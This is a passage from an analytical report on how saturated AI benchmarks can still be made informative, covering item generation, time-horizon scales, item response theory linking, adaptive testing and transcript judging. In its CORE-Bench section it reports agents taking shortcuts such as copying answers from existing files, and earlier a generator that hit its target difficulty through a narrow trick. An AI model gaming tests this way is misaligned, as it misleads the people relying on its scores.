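Deviations of this size are tolerable for a developer who wants to separate strong models, as the 63% example shows. A more serious limitation is that BeTaL controls only the average score. A batch of 100 items, each of which a model solves half the time, and a batch with 50 items at 95% and 50 at 5% both average 50%, but the mixed batch provides only a fifth as much information. The spatial template can produce very easy items. The paper's sample item lists five actions and asks where the board is at the end, but the board only turns around its own centre, so the answer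 is where it started.

The choice of target also changes what the headline score means. If a developer adjusts every new version until the latest model scores 50%, scores of 50% two years in a row don't measure progress. To show progress, the developer has to run the old and new models at the same settings, or report how hard the settings had to become. The settings are only a rough measure of difficulty, because a board twice as wide isn't twice as hard.

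### LogiHard: new logic on old questions

BeTaL needs a template for generating items, which is easier to write for board puzzles than for law or medicine. LogiHard starts from existing multiple-choice questions instead. In *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (May 2026), Liu, Weng and colleagues turn the four original options into statements I to IV and write new options that combine them. The model must select every new option that is correct.

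If the right answer to the original question is II, LogiHard treats statement II as true and the other three as false, which determines whether each combination is true.

| New option | Type | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Only II | Exactness | Yes |
| II or IV | Disjunction | Yes |
| Not III | Negation | Yes |
| Not I and not III | Compound negation | Yes |
| Only IV | Exactness | No |
| Not II | Negation | No |

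The types of option set the difficulty. The easy level uses only exactness, the medium level adds disjunctions, the hard level adds negations, and the expert level adds compound negations. Within the expert level, accuracy fell steadily from 52.1% for exactness to 33.4% for compound negation, so this ordering seems to match how hard the models find each type.

Liu and colleagues started with 6,235 questions from exams such as the Chinese civil service exam and the LSAT, the American law school admission test. To find the hardest, they had Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 solve them and scored its written reasoning on nine features, including how often it backtracked and how many steps it took. They kept the 2,000 highest-scoring questions and recombined 539 of them.

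Each model gets its own selection of questions from this ready-made pool. A program keeps separate estimates of the model's ability on unchanged and recombined questions. For each kind, it repeatedly picks the question that should provide the most information at the current estimate, and stops when the estimate's standard error falls below 0.3 or the model has answered 60 questions of that kind.

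All twelve models did much worse on the recombined questions. The table shows five of them, with the people who took part for comparison.

| | Original questions | Hard questions, unchanged | Hard questions, recombined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 82.0% | 69.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% | 57.4% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.1% | 56.8% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0% | 72.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 78.5% | 51.7% | 5.0% |
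| People | 84.0% | – | 79.5% |

Models scored between 26 points (GPT-5.4) and 56 points (DeepSeek-V3.2) lower on recombined questions than on unchanged ones. The abstract gives a range of 31% to 56%. Simpler changes, such as shuffling the options or replacing the right answer with "None of the Above", moved scores by less than 2.5 points.

The comparison between humans and models isn't quite fair. Thirty graduate volunteers answered the same 30 questions in both formats, so working on one version could have helped them with the other, whereas the models answered different questions in each format.

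LogiHard's lower scores also don't make it good at ranking the leading models. If we treat each score as the result of 60 independent questions, the 15-point gap between GLM-5 in first place and Gemini 3.1 Pro in ninth is about 1.8 standard errors, short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The overall spread of scores is wide mainly because three models did very badly.

The ability estimates should be a better basis for comparison than raw scores, because each model gets different questions. But the estimates depend on each question's difficulty and discrimination. Liu and colleagues calculated difficulty from features of Kimi's reasoning and assigned discrimination by option type, from about 0.8 for easy questions to 2.0 for expert ones, rather than estimating either from models' answers. An adaptive test should mostly give a model questions it has roughly an even chance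 of solving, so scores of 5% to 38% suggest that the formula underestimated the questions' difficulty or that the pool had too few easy ones.

The program also assumes too high a chance of guessing correctly. It uses one divided by the number of options, or 17% for six options, which is right only when a model picks a single option. When a model can pick several, six options allow 63 non-empty selections, so a random selection would be correct less than 2% of the time. Because the program overestimates how many correct answers come from guessing, it probably underestimates ability on the recombined questions and exaggerates the fall.

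The same assumptions affect the claim that the method needs only 12 to 22 questions per format. To reach the required precision, the test needs about ten well-chosen questions if discrimination really is 2.0, but about forty if it is 1.0. At least three models seem to have answered all 60 recombined questions, because their scores of 38.33%, 31.67% and 18.33% are not possible with fewer.

### What makes the generated items hard

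A generator can reach its target score without testing more of the intended skill. In one BeTaL run on arithmetic sequences, the target was 25%, but o4-mini had scored 100% in the earlier rounds. Grok 4, the generator, responded by using only power and multiplication, four times each. Both operations square the current number in this template, so a starting value of about 40 grows to a number with roughly 411 digits after eight steps.

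These problems may well be hard for a language model, but the designer has found only that the reference model struggles with very long numbers. The problems don't take clever reasoning. The checker runs the submitted operations and compares the result, so any mix of the two operations works as long as there are eight of them. Anyone who notices that the number of digits roughly doubles with each operation can solve them by counting.

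The number of steps in the template can also overstate the difficulty. In the paper's sample problem, the solver must find operations that turn 2.446 into 4.424. This takes only three steps: adding the number to itself, taking the square root and adding the result to itself. The template's sequences have five to ten operations, so the original sequence probably contained steps that cancelled each other out.

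LogiHard has a similar problem. When Liu and colleagues applied it to 128 MMLU questions, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 42.9%, which they present as evidence that the method works in any subject. But the recombined questions require the same knowledge of law or medical ethics as the originals, so almost all of the added difficulty comes from the logic of the options. Someone choosing a model for legal work would learn little from a main score based on the recombined questions.

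Much of the fall may come from all-or-nothing marking, which GDP.pdf also uses. Under this rule, a model that judged each of six options correctly 90% of the time, independently, would earn credit on only 53% of the questions. Models got 31.2% of the recombined questions right when one option was correct, but 12.4% when two or more were. Liu and colleagues also found that 58.3% of responses stopped after finding one or two correct options, even when the model had recognized others in its reasoning. Stopping early is a weakness in work that needs a complete list, such as finding every clause in a contract that breaks a rule, but it is different from poor legal or logical knowledge.

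To help separate the two, the developer could tell the model which original statement is right and ask only for the correct combinations. If the model still fails, the format is causing the difficulty. For BeTaL, the developer could change one setting at a time and see whether scores fall when the problems need more reasoning or only when the numbers get longer.

### Are the answers really known?

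Generated items should have more accurate answer keys than items selected because models fail them, since a program works out each answer. But the rules used to generate the items can be wrong, and one mistake in a template can affect thousands of items. The instructions in BeTaL's sample spatial item, for example, define both north and east as the direction of increasing y, though east should be increasing x. If the real items had the same wording, a model could lose credit for following it.

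The sample airline task has a mismatch too. The customer asks for a flight from New York to Detroit, while the reference actions search for one from Phoenix to Dallas. The checker compares the final state of the booking database, which searching doesn't change, so this error probably wouldn't affect the result. The same mismatch in a booking would make a correct response count as a failure.

LogiHard's answers are correct only if the original key is correct and the other three options are false. In many exam questions, the other options are not all false. One question asks which statement most effectively challenges a scholar's claim that smoking and drinking may not shorten life. The keyed answer is statement II, that the groups who avoid both have very poor diets. Statement III, that smoking and drinking are major causes of deadly cancers, also challenges the claim, so Claude Opus 4.6 rejected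 the option "not III and not IV". LogiHard counts that option as correct and gave the model no credit, although the paper also says that statement III challenges the argument.

Questions about what follows from a passage have a related ambiguity, because a conclusion that doesn't follow may still be true. When III doesn't follow, "Not III" is correct if it means that III is not the right answer, but may be incorrect if it means that III is false. The instructions to the models don't explain which reading to use. Liu and colleagues checked the recombined questions with an automatic theorem prover and regenerated 2.3% of them, but a theorem prover can only check the logic after someone has decided which statements count as false. The volunteers' score of 79.5% suggests that people usually understood the intended meaning, so the ambiguity can't explain all of the reported failures, but some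 of them may be sound answers.

Recombination also offers less protection against leaks than the paper claims. A model that remembers that statement II was right can work out all the new options without reading the passage, although a model that has memorized only the letter of the original answer gains nothing unless it connects the letter with a statement. Developers can also train models on the format itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a determined developer could overfit to these patterns, yet they recommend using recombined questions for training. If developers follow that advice, scores may rise quickly for reasons that have little to do with the subjects of the questions.

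### Does the reference model bias the benchmark?

The penalty for filter models should be smaller when a developer generates items than when it keeps only the items a model fails. BeTaL uses o4-mini's results to choose settings rather than individual items, then generates new items from those settings. But the settings can still target o4-mini's particular weaknesses. A model that handles long numbers better than o4-mini could do very well on the arithmetic task without being better at the puzzle.

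Dsouza and colleagues also ran the benchmarks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models had similar results on the airline task, but the new models' scores were further from the targets on the other two tasks. The harder settings were generally harder for the new models too. Dsouza and colleagues call this strong evidence that the benchmarks test fundamental abilities rather than weaknesses of one model. Three models are too few for that conclusion, and weaknesses that all three share would produce the same pattern.

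In LogiHard, Kimi K2.5 has a comparable role because its reasoning determined which questions counted as hard. This doesn't seem to have hurt its score on the recombined questions, which was 31.2%, the third highest of the twelve models. Choosing questions on which a model hesitates probably disadvantages it less than choosing those it gets wrong.

### Leaving the whole design to AI

In both methods, people decide what to measure and how to check the answers. Dsouza and colleagues went slightly further by asking Claude Opus 4.1 to invent the settings for the airline task. The model added some sensible ones, such as how cooperative the customer is and whether the customer reveals information gradually, but people still had to pick out the feasible settings and program them. With these settings, BeTaL at best came within 2 points of the medium and hard targets. On the two easier targets, deviations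 reached 24.4 points, compared with 15.6 for the settings people had designed.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave AI a much larger role in the work behind *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). AI models designed new evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to MIT Technology Review's account, as summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same account says models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task that depends on judgement.

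The verdict fits the evidence from BeTaL, whose designers often chose poor settings until they saw measured scores. Those scores show only whether a test is hard. A designer has no similarly quick way to check whether the test measures something worth knowing, so it has to judge that for itself. However, "useful" is a demanding standard that depends on what METR's researchers needed, and a design they wouldn't use might still be a reasonable first draft for someone else.

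## Putting easy and hard items on one scale: time horizons, capability indices and adaptive testing

Developers who know how difficult each item is don't have to choose one part of a benchmark to report as the main score. They can use item response theory to combine results on easy and hard items into one estimate of each model's ability, giving the most weight to the items that are most informative about that model. Several widely quoted measures of AI progress work in roughly this way. These measures need some items near the level of the best models, and they assume that easy and hard items test the same ability.

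### Difficulty in human working time

METR, the non-profit whose staff scored the AI-designed evaluations, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the two hours are how long the task takes a person.

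The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. For most of them, METR pays professionals to do the task as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the IRT curve again, with log t as the difficulty and log h as the ability. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon solves 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. As with the Korean exam problems, the difficulty doesn't depend on any model's results.

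The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Because repeated runs of a task often give the same result, running six tasks once each provides much more information about a model than running one task six times.

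The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time doesn't have to mean that ability is rising steadily.

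*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how errors in the human times affect the final results. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, since multiplying every human time by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the times for long tasks too short compared with those for short tasks. The available data can't rule this out.

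### When the long tasks run out

A benchmark with a time-horizon scale can still saturate. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for recent models more precise, but within weeks the larger set was no longer enough to prevent saturation.

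In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the benchmark was nearly saturated. Of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. The human completion times for many of the long tasks were also guessed rather than measured.

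The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom. That is about 3.6 doublings, or over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the suite had plenty of shorter tasks to show that the model was at least fairly good, but too few that were clearly beyond it. With β at 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon solves 98% of 15-minute tasks, and each one gives only about a twelfth as much information as a 12-hour task.

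Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours, just below the lower end of its successor's interval. Comparing the two models task by task would give stronger evidence of the improvement than comparing their intervals. But neither method can show how much longer the tasks could get before a model failed, if it can already do the longest ones in the set. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

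Uncertainty on the time-horizon scale grows as the useful tasks run out, so the wide interval is at least a visible warning. On an ordinary benchmark, the standard error instead shrinks near the top, so a saturated test can look very precise. The warning only helps if people quote the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours along with the 12-hour estimate, which is easier to remember.

METR could instead report the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, which would fall within the range of its shorter tasks. But it would need many more short tasks to measure this accurately, and faulty tasks would matter much more. If 2% of the tasks had graders that rejected every answer, even a perfect model would never reach 99%.

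### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR says in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it must build "much longer tasks" because models are advancing so quickly. Its November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America. Models kept improving exponentially on some kinds of work but remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

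Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier estimate of 12 hours in February fairly well, since that rate would give about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI announced Astra. This is only a rough check, because the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain and the set of tasks has changed.

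Measured progress was faster than Cotra had expected. In January her median forecast for the end of 2026 was a 24-hour horizon, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she had raised her guess to over 100 hours, but she doubted that her colleagues at METR could make enough suitable tasks to measure a horizon that long.

Cotra also doubts that the scale still makes sense at that length. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could easily do them in parallel. She suspects that many software projects lasting months are a bit like that, made up of many shorter tasks. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead. If Cotra is mostly right, a model that can reliably do two weeks of work may need only good planning and record-keeping to do six months of it, and adding ever longer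 tasks will do little to separate the best models.

The open-ended tasks are probably a better source of difficulty, but they are harder to fit on the same scale. Someone has to decide what counts as success, so the curve would depend on how strict that person is. Combining a poor result on such a task with a good one on a long coding task would also hide the difference between the two, which is the most interesting finding in the update.

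### Linking benchmarks through shared models

Most benchmarks lack human completion times, but developers can still put them on one scale if some models have taken more than one of them. A benchmark can compare models only while they score in the middle of its range, which doesn't last long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) joins many of these short periods into one long record. Its method, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, treats each benchmark a bit like a single item in item response theory, with its own difficulty, and estimates the difficulties and the models' abilities together.

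An example with invented scores shows how this works. Suppose A, B and C are models from three successive years, and only B has scores on both the old benchmark and the new one. For simplicity, assume all items within a benchmark are equally hard and have a discrimination of 1.

| Model | Score on the old benchmark | Score on the new benchmark | Estimated ability in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
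| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | – | 73% | 4 |

If the old benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, A's score of 50% puts its ability at 0 too, and B's 88% puts its ability at 2 logits. B scores 27% on the new benchmark, which puts its ability 1 logit below the benchmark's difficulty, so that difficulty must be 3. C's 73% puts its ability 1 logit above the difficulty, at 4.

A and C are therefore 4 logits apart, although they have taken no test in common. Running both on the same benchmark would not have helped much, because A would score about 5% on the new one and C about 98% on the old one, too close to the floor or ceiling for a precise estimate.

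The old benchmark no longer separates the leading models, but it is still needed to connect their results with earlier ones. In educational testing, items kept the same across versions for this purpose are called anchors. If a developer retires the easy items when the hard ones arrive, and nobody has run both on the same models, the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. Developers don't have to run every new flagship on the easy items. A smaller current model may score in the middle on both sets, which would make it a better link than the flagship, and it is much cheaper to run.

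The linking model's position on the scale matters because one percentage point corresponds to more logits near 0% or 100% than near 50%. If a few faulty answer keys lower B's score from 88% to 86%, its estimated ability falls by about 0.2 logits. A drop from 98% to 96% would lower the estimate by about 0.7 logits.

Random errors also accumulate along the chain. If the old benchmark has 500 items and the new one has 200, the estimated difficulty of the new benchmark has a standard error of about 0.21 logits when model B is the only link. A chain of four such links would have a standard error of about 0.42 logits. Using ten models as links instead of one reduces the error a good deal.

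Leaked test items cause an error that is harder to remove. Suppose B would have scored 83% on the old benchmark if it hadn't seen some of the items. Its true ability is then 1.6 logits rather than 2, and the overestimate makes the new benchmark seem 0.4 logits harder than it is. The estimated abilities of C and every later model linked through the new benchmark are then also 0.4 logits too high, even if C has never seen a leaked item. Adding more linking models won't remove the error if they have all seen the same leaked items.

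Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index alongside version 5 of the Intelligence Index to track capability over time "on one continuous scale". The Intelligence Index can't do that by itself because its scores also shift whenever its benchmarks change. The announcement doesn't explain how the company calculates the new scale. Any such scale needs tests that stay the same or models scored on both the old and new tests, and its accuracy depends on the number of these shared tests or models.

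A single scale can also hide differences between subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers and developers have focused their training. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark run without external tools, though there were too few earlier results to detect one reliably. An index that draws mostly on programming and mathematics would therefore overstate the rate of progress in other subjects.

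### Choosing items for each model

Adaptive testing uses the same scale to decide which items to run. The developer first estimates the difficulty of every item in a fixed pool from the results of earlier models. As in LogiHard, a program then repeatedly picks the remaining item expected to reveal the most about a new model. Fluid Benchmarking, introduced by Hofmann and colleagues in 2025, does this for items with right-or-wrong answers. A weak model gets mostly easy items and a strong one mostly hard items, but their results are on one scale, so the developer doesn't have to choose which group of items supplies the main score.

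The saving can be large when most of the pool is too easy. Suppose the pool has 1,000 items, all with a discrimination of 1, and a strong model has a 95% chance of solving each of 900 items and a 50% chance of solving each of the other 100.

| Items the model takes | Standard error of its ability, in logits |
|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.38 |
| The 100 most informative | 0.20 |
| All 1,000 | 0.12 |

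A random selection would need about 370 items to be as precise as the best 100, though running the whole pool is still the most precise. Adaptive testing saves money and time, but it can't make a saturated pool informative again.

Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended the method to tasks with partial credit, such as translation and summarisation. They estimated the items' difficulty using 17 models, then ranked four others, and repeated this with five different groups of four. Their program keeps testing only models that are next to each other in the ranking and whose order is still uncertain. When it could test either of two models, it tends to choose the cheaper one, and it can report a tie if the money runs out before their order is clear.

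With 2% of the full testing budget, the adaptive rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.75 with the rankings from all the items. Kendall's τ is 1 when every pair of models is in the same order in both rankings and −1 when every pair is reversed. Random selection with the same budget reached about 0.62, and a fixed subset of the items that best separated strong models from weak ones reached 0.71.

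Four models form six pairs, so 0.75 means that about three rankings out of four had one pair in the wrong order. The advantage over the fixed subset is roughly 5 pairs out of 270 across all the tests, which could easily be chance. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing good items rather than from giving each model a different selection. A fixed subset is also simpler, because every model answers the same items and anyone can compare the models' answers directly.

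The fixed subset will go out of date faster, though, because the most informative items change as models improve. An adaptive test can move on to harder items as long as the pool has them. But the difficulty estimates for those items come from earlier models, few of which solved them, so the test is least reliable for the strongest new models. If none of the earlier models solved a right-or-wrong item, their results put no upper limit on its difficulty.

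The 2% also excludes running the first group of models on every item. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the method's savings make up for this initial testing after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset. A public leaderboard could realistically reach that number, as could a company that tests every version of its model during training. A developer might never reach it on a benchmark that saturates in eight months.

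### Do hard items test the same ability?

All these methods assume that a model's results on easy items predict its results on hard ones. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by checking whether newer models have improved more on hard tasks than a general rise in ability would explain. It counted models as newer if they came out in or after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering.

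In METR's data, progress seems to have moved towards longer tasks. The table shows the yearly gain in success rates in percentage points. The last column gives the gain that the simplest IRT model predicts for the later period, assuming that every AI model has a single ability and all items have the same discrimination.

| Human time for the task | Gain before September 2024 | Gain afterwards | Predicted gain afterwards |
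|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

The single-ability model correctly predicts that gains are fastest on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes. AI models already solved nearly all the shortest tasks, so they had little left to gain, while rising ability let them solve more of the longer ones. Meng and colleagues conclude that this accounts for most of the shift. But the fit is far from perfect. The predicted gain on tasks of 1 to 4 minutes is almost twice the actual gain, and on tasks over four hours, AI models gained 8 points a year more than predicted.

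Those extra 8 points may come from newer scaffolds, the programs that give a model tools and manage its work, rather than from the models themselves. Researchers usually test newer models with newer scaffolds, so METR's data can't separate the two effects. Meng and colleagues therefore used results from 66 models on LiveCodeBench, in which a model writes a program directly from a description of the problem. The results cover 322 easy, 383 medium and 350 hard problems, with difficulty labels taken from human programming contests.

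The test has two steps:

1. Estimate each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only, and keep that estimate fixed.
2. Compare the newer models' results on the hard problems with what their ability predicts. In logits, the prediction is αθ + c, where θ is the model's ability, c depends on the problem, and α is the discrimination of hard problems relative to the others. Any extra gain for the newer models is δ.

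Choosing α is difficult. If success on hard problems depends more strongly on ability than success on easy ones, more capable models will do especially well on hard problems without any special skill at them. Meng and colleagues could not reliably estimate α and δ at the same time, because a higher value of one makes up for a lower value of the other, so they fixed α at several values instead.

| Assumed relative discrimination, α | Extra gain on hard problems, δ | 95% interval |
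|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.35 logits | 1.15 to 1.58 |
| 0.83 | 0.74 logits | 0.48 to 0.99 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 logits | 0.16 to 0.67 |

Their main result is the last row, an extra gain of 0.40 logits, which raises the success rate on hard problems from about 18% to 25%. Setting α to 1.00 is reasonably cautious, because their best estimate of 0.83 would make the extra gain larger. But the effect disappears if α is about 1.22, and the interval of 0.16 to 0.67 treats α as known. Raising α by 0.2 would lower the estimate from about the middle of that interval to below its lower end.

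In the table, the extra gain falls by about 2 logits for each unit of α, which implies that the newer models were on average about 2 logits more able than the older ones. General ability then explains roughly five-sixths of the newer models' gain on hard problems (2 of 2.4 logits). Treating ability as a single quantity is therefore a decent approximation, at least for these programming problems.

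The remaining sixth is less certain than the main interval suggests. Only 14 of the 66 models are from before September 2024, and all 66 come from just 11 families. When Meng and colleagues allowed for differences between families, the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.73, which includes zero. Leaving out OpenAI's models reduced the estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, before a small correction for bias. But the effect appeared in problems from both contest websites in the benchmark. It was also larger, at 0.67, when they used only problems published after a model's release, so leaked answers probably don't explain it. The evidence favours a real extra gain, mainly among the strongest reasoning models, but its size is quite uncertain.

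### What this means for replacing easy items

If one ability explained all the results, a developer could replace an easy slice with a hard one and convert the old scores using models tested on both, and only the precision would change. The conversion is less dependable if reasoning models gain an extra 0.4 logits on hard problems. A reasoning model expected to solve half of a hard slice, based on its results on easier problems, would then actually solve about 60%.

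The choice of linking models then affects the whole scale. Suppose the hard slice has an estimated difficulty of 3 logits when older models are the link. With reasoning models as the link, the estimate would be about 2.6, because they do better on the hard slice than their easy-slice scores predict. Later models would seem about 0.4 logits more able with the first link than with the second. A developer should therefore use both kinds of model as links and check whether the difficulty estimates agree. If they don't, reporting separate ability estimates for the easy and hard items would be more honest than reporting a single one.

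The developer can make that check only by keeping the easy items and the older models' results on them. Meng and colleagues found no suitable second benchmark on which to repeat their test. Each mathematics contest they tried had results from at most two of the older models, and nobody can now test the leading models of that period because the companies no longer offer them.

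## What saturated items can still show: transcripts and the CORE-Bench case

Easy items are worth keeping as anchors that link old scores to new ones. They may also help to assess the newest models, because a model working on an item produces much more than a right answer. Two studies from 2026 looked beyond correctness, including at how models reach their answers, how much they cost to run and how reliable they are. Saturation also affects safety testing, because developers have used failures on easy tests as evidence that a model isn't dangerous, and the best models now pass many of those tests.

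### Estimating ability from correct answers

A transcript is the record of a model's work on an item, including its written reasoning and its use of tools. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other organisations tested whether transcripts of correct answers reveal how able a model is. They simulated saturation using past results:

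1. Group models by the half-year in which they came out. Use the models from one half-year as references and those from the next as targets.
2. Count an item as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it.
3. Measure every model's ability on the remaining, harder items with IRT.
4. Predict each target's ability from its correct transcripts on up to 100 saturated items.

The main test covered 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

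Pairwise judging worked best. A language model judge reads two correct transcripts for the same item and picks the one that seems to come from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders, in case it favours the first transcript. Comparisons between reference models show how the judge's choices relate to differences in ability. For example, suppose these comparisons show that each extra logit of ability adds 0.5 to the log odds that the judge picks a model. If the judge picks a new model over a reference model 62% of the time, the log odds are about 0.5, so the new model should be about 1 logit more able.

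The researchers also tried having a judge rate each transcript from 1 to 10. In addition, they tried predicting ability from 13 simple features, such as length and the number of hedging words, or from a numerical representation of the text. Their baseline gives every target the average ability of the reference models. The table shows the mean squared errors.

| Domain | Baseline | Simple features | Numerical representation | Ratings from 1 to 10 | Pairwise judging |
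|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| All four domains | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging had a squared error 5.3 times lower than the baseline's. The typical error fell by a smaller factor, from about 1.17 logits to 0.51. The other methods also had lower average errors than the baseline, but none was significantly better once the researchers accounted for how stable the predictions were.

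### Does it separate the newest models?

The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than the previous half-year's. A developer with a saturated benchmark has the harder problem of finding out which new model is best. One way to check whether the judge helps is to compare its error with the spread of the new models' abilities (their average squared distance from their mean). Someone who used that mean as the estimate for all eight models would have an error equal to the spread.

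| Domain | Judge's error, late 2025 | Spread, late 2025 | Judge's error, early 2026 | Spread, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Coding | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The judge clearly did better than a single estimate only for coding in late 2025. This comparison is approximate because the spreads come from the models' overall abilities, which seem to vary somewhat less than their abilities on the harder items alone. Still, much of what the judge detected was probably that the new models were better as a group, which a simple extrapolation can also predict. For the early 2026 models, assuming the previous half-year's average gain would repeat cuts the baseline's error by a factor of nearly 3, compared with nearly 4 for the judge.

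Some target models also failed some of the "saturated" items. When the researchers kept only the items that every reference and target model had solved, the judge's error rose from 19% of the baseline's to 49%. It was 19% in coding, 40% in cybersecurity, 81% in mathematics and 118% in science. Coding and cybersecurity transcripts record many separate decisions, while an answer to a science question may take only a few lines, so there is less to compare.

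### When the judges fail

The researchers ran ten half-year tests in mathematics and science, going back to early 2024, and pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of them. The worst failure was in mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared among the targets. Judges from late 2024 underestimated these models by 2.1 to 3.0 logits. If such a model's actual chance of solving an item was 50%, an error of that size would lower the estimate to between 5% and 11%. Hiding the reasoning from the judges roughly halved the squared error, but the error was still large.

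A judge can prefer an answer for superficial reasons. On a GPQA Diamond question about quantum mechanics, the judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer to one from the weaker gpt-oss-20b because GLM-5.2 had written out a derivation, but it missed a mistake in that derivation. The judge still picked the better model, but the same preference might make models trained to answer more briefly look less capable. Judging more items doesn't always fix this, because a consistent bias doesn't average out.

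Another obstacle is that the companies behind most leading models don't publish the models' reasoning. Removing the reasoning from transcripts made the errors three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. In coding, judges without any reasoning still beat the baseline on all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Pairwise judging is fairly cheap, at $55 to $105 per half-year of models. But it can't fully replace harder items, because someone still has to measure the reference models' abilities on items they don't all solve. The reference models also have to be recent. With 2023 models as references, the error for the early 2026 models in science rose from 0.25 to 10.39. Transcripts can therefore help while a harder benchmark is being built, or reduce the number of models that have to be tested on it.

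### CORE-Bench after its scores reached the top

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. In the hardest version, the agent receives a paper's code and data and must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists scores of 33.3% for GPT-4.1 and 26.7% for GPT-5 on the 45 tasks. Nicholas Carlini then submitted a new scaffold that ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. According to the leaderboard's page *CORE-Bench Hard*, this setup did so much better, especially after some grading corrections, that the leaderboard's team declared the benchmark solved.

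Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) continued studying CORE-Bench in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They first read the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers an agent could copy from an existing file. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to encounter these problems. The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, including ten new ones. The best agent solved all 39 and several others solved 38, so accuracy still can't distinguish the top agents.

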